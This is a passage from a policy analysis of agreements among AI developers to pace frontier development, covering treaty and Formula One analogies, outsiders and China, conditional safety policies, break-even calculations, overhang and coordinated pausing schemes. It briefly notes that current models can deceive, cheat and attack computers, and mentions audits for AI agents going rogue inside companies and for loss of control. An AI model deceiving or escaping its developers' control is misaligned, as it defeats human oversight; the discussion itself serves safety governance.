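| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had demanded 70 per cent, which its planners thought sufficient to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60. In return for accepting less, Japan got the United States and Britain to agree not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, their larger fleets were less of a threat to Japan, which made the unequal limit acceptable. A trailing AI developer might likewise accept a lower cap in return for chips or for the leader's safety research.

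The treaty stopped the battleship race. It also capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on the total, so the navies soon competed in building cruisers up to that size, until another treaty limited those too in 1930. The ratio, which kept Japan in third place, caused lasting resentment. Many Japanese officers regarded it as a sign of inferiority, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

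AI developers would find such a ratio harder to keep. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, and engineers improved warships' capability per ton far more slowly than researchers improve AI capability per unit of compute. The five signatories also owned nearly all the world's modern battleships. Limiting navies saved taxpayers money, so nobody had reason to suspect a cartel, whereas limiting AI developers comes at their customers' expense.

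### Formula One's sliding scale

Formula One motor racing takes the opposite approach and handicaps the leader. The FIA, the sport's governing body, rations the wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations that teams use to design their own cars' aerodynamics. Under the scale it introduced for 2022, the champion team received 70 per cent of a standard allowance and the runner-up 75 per cent, rising in steps of five points to 115 per cent for the tenth team. The standard was 320 wind-tunnel runs in each period of about eight weeks, so the champion had 224 runs and the last team 368. The FIA updated the ranking halfway through each season.

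Everyone follows the same formula, but it is designed to favour those who are behind. The leading teams accept this partly because close races attract the audience that pays them all, and partly because any of them may be behind next year. For the three developers, a sliding scale might let A's compute grow by 30 per cent a year, B's by 50 per cent and C's by 100 per cent. After two years they would have 16.9, 11.25 and 4 units. A would then have 1.5 times as much compute as B, down from twice as much, and about four times as much as C, down from ten times.

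Narrowing the gap between developers is good for competition but can be bad for safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader takes more risks when its lead is narrow, and Gan found that closely matched rivals need more monitoring. A sliding scale that limits leaders more tightly might therefore weaken the agreement it was meant to make fair. It also rewards a developer for looking weaker than it is. A racing team that hides its speed loses points and prize money, but an AI developer can keep its best model private and still use it for research.

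Formula One's governing body, the FIA, has capped team spending since 2021. In October 2022 it found that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cap by about £1.9 million, or 1.6 per cent, though it said the excess would have been only about £0.4 million if the team had treated a tax credit correctly. Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10 per cent cut in its aerodynamic testing for 12 months. As the new champion, it was already due to drop to 70 per cent of the standard testing allowance, so the penalty reduced this to 63 per cent. Its team principal, Christian Horner, predicted that the cut would slow the car by between a quarter and half a second a lap, but Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023.

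Taking away some of the rationed resource is a sensible penalty because it targets the advantage the breach may have given. But this penalty came ten months after the season ended, and Max Verstappen kept the drivers' title he had won for Red Bull on the final lap of the final race. Horner's forecast is also a reason to be wary of a developer's own estimate of how much a rule will set it back.

The FIA could take ten months because the breach endangered no one. It also writes the rules, audits the accounts and decides who may race, so no outsider can enter a Grand Prix with a car developed using unlimited wind tunnel time. But an AI developer not bound by a shared limit can sell to the same customers as those that are.

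### Developers outside the limit

Coverage is the share of frontier development done by developers that the limit binds. This percentage can mislead, because the limit's effect depends mostly on how far the strongest outsider is behind the signatories. If the signatories do 90 per cent of frontier development but the one outsider is level with them, the outsider takes the lead immediately and the frontier advances as fast as before. A limit that covers only 60 per cent can still delay frontier advances by up to two years if every outsider is two years behind.

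Let *L* be that outsider's lag in months, and let *s* be the signatories' speed under the limit as a fraction of full speed. If the outsider continues at full speed, it catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then the limit has delayed the frontier by *L* months, the most it can. The table applies this to three limits, assuming that developers would otherwise release a model every four months and that each limit adds its full waiting period to every release cycle.

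| Outsider's lag, and the longest possible delay | Half speed | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level after 6 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 28 months |

Once the outsider has caught up, further restraint only lets it take the lead. In practice, outsiders may take longer to catch up because they will have less to copy, which is the reasoning behind Gan's catch-up formula.

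The limit can still do some good after that point, depending on where the danger comes from. If each of four developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident, and three of them halve theirs by slowing down, the combined risk falls from about 4 per cent to 2.5, regardless of who is leading. But if the main danger comes from the first developer to reach some critical capability, the three have only changed which company that will be, and the new leader may be more careless.

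American companies that decline to join are the easiest outsiders to deal with, because Congress can bind them by law. Amodei says some coordination among companies in democratic countries will need government support, and he wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has. Until there is a law, one well-funded frontier company that refuses to join can remove almost all the benefit of a voluntary limit.

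New entrants are seldom dangerous at first, but a rule written around the incumbents' current size would keep them small. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's June proposal, reports analysts' view that a pause would immediately raise barriers to entry and so extend Anthropic's advantage. The parties can avoid most of this effect by exempting developers below a certain level of compute or capability. The exemption has to end before a newcomer reaches the frontier, or an incumbent's investors could fund a new company that the rule doesn't cover.

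Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify the models. A limit on training can bind these developers like any others, but a limit on deployment has to apply before publication, because afterwards the developer no longer controls the copies. According to the same article, thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source communities are advancing AI, and no global pause could cover them all. That is true, but few of them have the compute to train a frontier model. A limit on frontier development can leave most of them out and lose little of its effect, provided that the parties monitor the few that are close to having enough compute.

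### Whether a limit without China can be justified

No American law or company agreement can bind Chinese developers. Some critics consider this reason enough to reject a limit. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down without China would give China the lead. Amodei took a similar view at the start of 2026, writing that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

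Anthropic's CEO now distinguishes between stopping AI development and pacing it. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under his plan, pacing can start among democratic countries, because their lead gives them some time to slow down. To protect that lead, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop chip smuggling and Chinese remote access to data centres abroad.

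Chinese commentators object to that combination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These speakers have interests of their own, but their complaint follows from the plan's terms, under which Chinese developers would join after export controls had weakened their position.

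In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to bring about a mutual one. Japan's departure from the naval treaty supports their premise, but it also raises a doubt about their remedy, because a country that accepts an unequal bargain under pressure may leave once it feels strong enough.

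Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two governments could manage without trust if they agreed on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country with half its rival's missiles can still deter an attack, but nobody knows whether a country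 with the second-best AI could do the same.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the lead matters this much. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not by itself produce weapons, energy or allies. If he is right, a rival catching up would be much less of a disaster, and the signatories could hold back for longer. But his argument is much weaker if a small lead can grow quickly through automated research.

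A limit that leaves out China can be justified for as long as the signatories keep their lead. If that lead is six months, a 60-day wait on every model would use up four months of it in a year, and a 90-day wait about five. On these assumptions, the signatories would still be ahead after one year of either wait, but not after two. The limit should therefore end automatically, or at least come up for review, when the strongest Chinese model comes within an agreed distance of the signatories' best.

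Tighter export controls could extend the lead over China and the time it allows, but they would also give China more reason to reject the agreement needed for any longer limit. Practical cooperation has at least begun, with White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have already written the problem of outsiders into their own safety policies, in clauses that make some duties depend on what competitors do.

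Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still applying the existing framework to its newest model on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

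The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was vaguer. It recommended its measures for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the document, so an assessor should check the current wording.

Anthropic built its current policy, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), around the problem. This version has applied since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When the company dropped its old pledge, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in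 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

The company still makes some promises regardless of its rivals, such as protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, some measures that used to be unilateral commitments are now only recommendations to the industry. Three further commitments apply in particular circumstances:

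| Circumstances | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its risks are contained | Match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it can |
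| A competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable," roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

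The table has a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one serious competitor is careless. A close race is also the most likely case, since OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level.

These clauses also interact badly, because one careless outsider could let two careful developers weaken their safeguards even if neither had given the other a reason to. Suppose the two developers' safeguards would score 9 and 8 out of 10, and an outsider releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. A developer with OpenAI's clause could drop from 9 to 4 and still be more protective than the outsider, although it would have to argue that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen. A developer with Anthropic's policy would no longer have to match its careful rival, since not every competitor was careful.

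Conditions of this kind suit a stag hunt, and a conditional promise that a company keeps is worth more than an unconditional one that it later abandons. But when each company judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition, it will be tempted to find that they have not. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which circumstances apply. Developers that sign a shared limit should agree that it takes priority over these clauses, so that an outsider's conduct can loosen the limit only in ways the parties have agreed in advance.

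### When the leader proposes the limit

The companies proposing limits are also the ones that would benefit from freezing the current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) makes this charge against Amodei. He thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which Anthropic would revise whenever they got in its way. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei published the plan. Amodei also wants the government to require other companies to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already has, which would place little burden on Anthropic. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. By contrast, OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to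 ABC News.

Others share the suspicion. Fudan University notes that Anthropic published its June proposal three days after filing confidentially to go public. It quotes the industry analyst Holger Mueller, who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to preserve the current competitive order or slow its rivals while it regrouped. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the leading companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

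Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission, but this is his own account of his own company. The two delays that Anthropic imposed on itself in November, which no rival had to match, are better evidence. They put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though a modest one for a company in a strong position. Requiring developers to wait before using new models for research would also burden Anthropic heavily, because it relies on Claude for most of its code. But the export controls he recommends plainly help American developers against Chinese ones.

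Karpf's argument from motive is weaker than it seems, because almost any safety rule will favour the company best prepared for it, and a rule can protect the public even if its author profits. His point about enforcement is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors get results because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. Evaluators whom a developer admits voluntarily depend on its goodwill, and the poorly paid ones may hope to work for it. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. To answer him, Amodei would have to rely on the statute he now proposes, which would make evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer.

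An assessor can test the charge without guessing at motives by asking the proposer to accept a version of the rule that does less to protect its position. If the leader has suggested a percentage cap on growth, for example, the assessor could propose a fixed yearly increase instead, or an exemption that lets smaller rivals catch up. The leader may have a good safety reason to refuse, such as the danger of a closer race. But if it accepts only versions that preserve its lead, Karpf's explanation becomes the more likely one.

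## Weighing the delay against its cost and against lighter measures

A limit that every developer has reason to keep, and that burdens them all equally, can still do the public more harm than good. Customers wait longer for better models, and everyone who would benefit from discoveries made with those models waits longer too. An assessor has to compare that loss with the danger the delay removes, and then ask whether a milder measure would remove as much of the danger.

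### The break-even point

Suppose a limit delays better AI by *m* months, each month costs the public *B* in lost benefits, and the disaster that people fear would cost *L*. The delay is worth its cost if

reduction in the chance of disaster > *m* × *B* / *L*.

With the invented values *B* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, a twelve-month delay costs 12, so it must lower the chance of disaster by 12/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points, to break even. The level of risk matters less here than how fast it falls, so a limit that lowered the chance from 10 per cent to 8 would pass, but one that lowered it only to 9 would fail.

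A limit can be justified overall and still last too long. In this example, a month of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by at least 0.1 points. Suppose safety work lowers it by 0.3 points in each of the first three months, 0.15 in each of the next three and 0.05 in each of the last six. The full year lowers the chance by 1.65 points, more than the 1.2 required. But the last six months lower it by only 0.3 points, half of the 0.6 required. A six-month limit would leave the public 7.5 units better off, compared with 4.5 for a twelve-month limit.

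Incomplete coverage raises the break-even point. If some developers stay outside and only 60 per cent of the risk reduction remains, the limit must be one that would cut risk by 1.2/0.6, or 2 points, if everyone joined. If a careless outsider also takes the lead and adds 0.3 points of risk, the required cut rises to (1.2 + 0.3)/0.6, or 2.5 points. The public's loss may also shrink, because customers can buy from the outsider. If that lowers *B* to 0.8, the required cut falls from 2.5 points to 2.1.

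Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithmic research is harder to restrain than access to chips, so any computing power that escapes the limit becomes more effective as methods improve while the limit lasts. But the AI Futures Project expects American restraint to slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

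### How much time a limit buys

A 60-day waiting period does not delay dangerous AI by exactly 60 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives AI Futures Project's estimates for Amodei's proposed wait and for the two delays Anthropic imposed on itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same group's model to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by group members Larsen and Dean (2026), estimates the effect of a stricter rule that would let developers use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to improve capabilities.

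| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
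| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits gain only a few months because researchers keep using the newest model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Anthropic's six-week delay achieves less than its 14-day wait, although it sounds longer, because it holds back one training run while other research continues. All these figures come from one group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. In the invented example, a 126-day delay would still break even at only about 0.4 points, so it could be worthwhile even if it is too short to solve the problem.

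Slower growth in compute could buy more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves with the compute that developers spend on experiments. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these assumptions imply that

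growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute.

Halving compute's growth rate, for example from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, would therefore halve the horizon's growth rate too. Moving from eight-hour tasks to month-long ones, of about 167 working hours, takes 4.4 doublings. That would take 19 months at the recent pace of 131 days per doubling and 38 months at half that pace, a delay of about 19 months.

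Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. Recent progress has been faster, so the proportional rule is more useful than the dates.

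One weakness of the rule is its assumption that compute for experiments is the bottleneck in research, which excludes a software intelligence explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. But if AI systems doing research could improve methods without more chips, a limit on compute would delay progress much less, just when delay mattered most. The model's empirical test also covers only two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

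Some of this slowdown may happen without any limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that ever larger data centres and chip plants take years to build. An assessor should credit a limit only with the delay it adds to the slowdown that would happen anyway.

### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would greatly reduce the risk. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He also wants time for outside evaluators to check the results and for the public to debate how society should use the technology.

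Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a risk can fall a long way and still be high. Suppose it starts at 20 per cent. If Amodei is right, it might fall to 10 per cent in 18 months, or nearly 7 percentage points a year. If Lifland is right, it might take ten years to reach 1 per cent, which is still an average of 1.9 points a year, above the break-even rate of 1.2. His view therefore supports a longer limit, and would count against a short one only if the early months barely reduced the risk.

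A delay of the same length may also help more at one time than another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it, because researchers can then test the system itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, then slower progress once the easy gains run out. He would often move quickly to build the system and then pause before deploying it.

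Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers it dangerous to wait so long because measures to slow development may work more slowly than expected, spies may steal the methods from companies with poor security, and governments would have little time to coordinate. Carlsmith favours restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step. This avoids having to guess the right moment to pause, and it suits pacing better than a single halt does.

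A developer that asks for time should be able to say which experiments it will run, and with how many staff and how much compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer that shifts compute away from capabilities raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 per cent. If a proposal slows products without any such shift, an assessor has no reason to expect the risk to fall, and the proposal looks much more like a cartel.

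### What the public would go without

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom also considers the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people now have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). In his models that allow for waiting, the best delay is usually months or a few years.

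Bostrom counts only people now alive, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". Roughly 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks such a reduction would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. More generally, McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk only if AI's share of it is high relative to that of other causes, such as engineered pandemics.

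These sums attribute every death during the delay to the delay itself, which is too much for a modest limit. About 21 million people die in 126 days, or 0.27 per cent of the world's population. If the postponed AI would have saved all of them, the delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.27 percentage points to offset those deaths. If it would have saved one in fifty, 0.005 points would be enough. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and expects a surge of AI-designed candidates to clog it. If regulators are the bottleneck, delaying the models by a few months will delay patients' treatment by less than that.

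A long delay is much harder to justify if the disaster it might prevent is smaller. Suppose the danger is an attack like the one Amodei fears from a hostile botnet, that it would do $500 billion of damage, and that better models are worth $10 billion a month. A year's delay then costs $120 billion and has to lower the chance of the attack by 24 percentage points to be worthwhile. Any limit would struggle to achieve that, so a defender of a long delay has to argue that much worse disasters are likely enough to matter. For threats to human survival, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth against existential risk. It finds that, under a wide range of assumptions, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk.

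A temporary delay might also become permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, which a pause would break. Grace (2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*) thinks this unlikely, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. The worry applies mainly to a full stop. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, so developers could earn more from existing models while spending less on new ones. Customers would wait longer for a better model but could use the present one more, which lowers *B*.

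### Computing power saved up during a pause

If chips keep improving while developers hold back, the developers may advance rapidly when the limit ends. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that resumes large training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

A pause can lose its benefit if developers catch up afterwards. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away and developers stop for 12. If progress then resumes at its old rate, the danger arrives after 36 months. If developers catch up completely, they fit two years of progress into one, and the danger arrives after 24 months, as it would have without the pause. The public has then gone through a year's delay without gaining any extra time. An assessor should therefore count every month of waiting against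 the pause, but count in its favor only the months by which it postpones the danger.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects little catching up after a pause, because the pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories and research. One reader replied by imagining a three-year pause in which chipmakers release three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power by the end. This assumes chipmakers would keep up their pace while their biggest customers could not use the new chips for training, which is doubtful for a long pause but quite plausible for a short one. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no precedents, though few technologies depend on an input that improves as fast as chips do.

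Pacing leads to a smaller jump in progress when the limit ends than a halt does, since developers keep training and the world keeps adapting to each new model. But developers under a cap on research compute still have their chips, so one that had cut its capabilities work from 64 per cent of its compute to 15 could more than quadruple the compute for that work overnight once the cap ended. Raising the cap in steps would avoid that sudden increase, but the limit would last longer.

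### Whether something lighter would do

An agreement among rivals should have to do better than lighter measures, as well as better than no action. Suppose that lowering the chance of disaster by one point is worth 10 units. If the twelve-month limit lowers it by 2 points at a cost of 12 units, and compulsory testing lowers it by 1.2 points at a cost of 2, the limit leaves the public 8 units better off and testing leaves it 10 better off. The limit's extra 0.8 points of protection are worth 8 units but cost another 10. If competition weakens the tests so much that they achieve only 0.5 points, the limit comes out ahead. The comparison therefore depends on how well each lighter measure works when developers are competing. Competition lawyers ask a related question about whether a restraint is necessary.

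Disclosure is the least burdensome measure. Amodei says Anthropic backed transparency laws first because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, but he now considers such laws insufficient. Larsen and Dean want developers to log how they use their compute, publish the share that goes to each use, and let an independent auditor verify the figures. That could be enough if each developer prefers to keep to the limits as long as the others do (a stag hunt), but not if each gains by breaking them whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

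Amodei's next step is compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with the government able to block releases. Unlike a fixed delay, testing can let safe models through quickly and hold dangerous ones back. Bostrom finds that this flexibility improves the outcome even with crude tests, but crude tests miss many dangerous systems. If a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing one passes three tests in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. A system with a 20 per cent chance passes all three about half the time.

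Westover doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so he expects commercial pressure to decide the close cases. Tests before release also come too late to address the risks of internal use, as the Hugging Face attack showed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period, starting at 10 days, before a developer could use a new version internally for anything else. Training could continue during the tests, which would avoid an overhang and give developers no reason to submit fewer versions. But developers could still race on everything that happens before testing.

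Liability deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the law should keep liability and add regulation, because neither is enough alone.

A statute can restrict developers as tightly as any agreement, so it is not always lighter in its effects. But it spares rivals from having to negotiate over how fast to compete. Carlsmith considers solving such coordination problems one of the basic functions of a state. A statute does not solve the problem of foreign competition, however, and Congress can take several years to pass one. That wait is the best argument for an agreement, but it also means the agreement should cover only the few measures that cannot wait, and only until the law replaces it. Even then, a voluntary limit could weaken the pressure on Congress to pass the law.

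### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the probabilities used in such calculations, and that a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Westover says there is no mature science of risk assessment, and Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable for now.

Anyone who decides on a limit without estimating how much it would lower the chance of disaster is still relying on an implicit estimate. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, anyone who rejects a twelve-month limit because the delay would lose too much is acting as if the limit would lower that chance by less than 1.2 percentage points. Writing the estimate down lets others challenge it and can show what a dispute is about. Suppose one assessor thinks the limit would lower the chance by 3 points but puts *L* at 200, so the break-even point is 6 and the limit fails. Another expects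 only half a point but puts *L* at 10,000, so the break-even point is 0.12 and the limit passes. The first assessor rejects the limit despite expecting more from safety research, so the two should be arguing about how bad a disaster could be.

The calculation is least helpful when *L* is enormous. Grace considers the stakes of over-regulation tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and a large enough *L* would justify almost any delay. Carlsmith supports restraint but warns against reasoning this way, because a long pause exposes people to other catastrophes that safe AI might have prevented. Those catastrophes count against the delay, and they grow with *L* too. For the same reason, he thinks the case for continuing a pause must depend on how much safer each further month makes AI, which the parties can judge better after the first few months than before they start.

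## Writing the terms and checking that they are kept

Developers that agree to slow down still have to settle what starts the limit, what ends it, who decides, and what happens to a party that breaks it or leaves. Vague terms are easy to sign because each company can interpret them its own way, but they fail when following them would mean giving up a product launch and a company's lawyers find an interpretation that allows it to go ahead.

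### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out the fullest set of terms so far. Under their scheme, developers work at full speed until a test finds a dangerous capability in somebody's model, such as skill at hacking or at designing biological weapons. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
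2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
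5. Work resumes once the models reach an agreed safety threshold.

This scheme stops all developers only if a model fails its tests, whereas the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have stopped them regardless of test results. Customers lose little as long as every model passes. Developers also have a reason to share safety methods, since a rival's failure stops their own work too.

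That link between rivals could discourage thorough testing, because the developer that finds a danger will probably stay stopped the longest. If it needs four months to repair its model and its rivals need one month to check theirs, it loses three months to them. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leader could declare a false alarm to hold its rivals back, or a trailing developer could do so to catch up. Having an outside auditor run the tests reduces all these temptations.

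They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who ends the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from the press and whistleblowers | Each developer | Public pressure may be weaker than the profit from continuing |
| Pausing agreement | Auditor | The other developers, using contractual penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
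| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal duty | Auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between protecting the public and being acceptable to developers, and that the law should eventually require pausing. The versions also differ in antitrust risk, which Lawfare links to how much each commits developers to do.

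Four competing developers have since moved some way towards having a mutual auditor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR spent the same four weeks assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the danger of AI agents going rogue inside each company. The findings did not oblige any of the companies to pause.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm by testing models and restricting their use. They neglect joint responses to emergencies when prevention fails, because everyone would benefit from these responses but only a few companies would pay for them. Mengesha recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where the parties make commitments in advance, share protocols and keep a permanent venue for coordination.

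Both leading companies now support something like Alaga and Schuett's trigger. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on research compute because thresholds reward developers for making models safer. A government agency could stop a training run if the model's safety had not kept up with its capability. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on capability that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work, but they did not say who would enforce the limits.

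### What starts the limit

The parties can start a limit on a fixed date, after an event or when a measurement crosses a threshold. Nobody can dispute a date, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are. An event, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, is usually clear once someone notices it, but it may already have done harm. A threshold can trigger the limit before any harm occurs, if the parties agree on the measurement.

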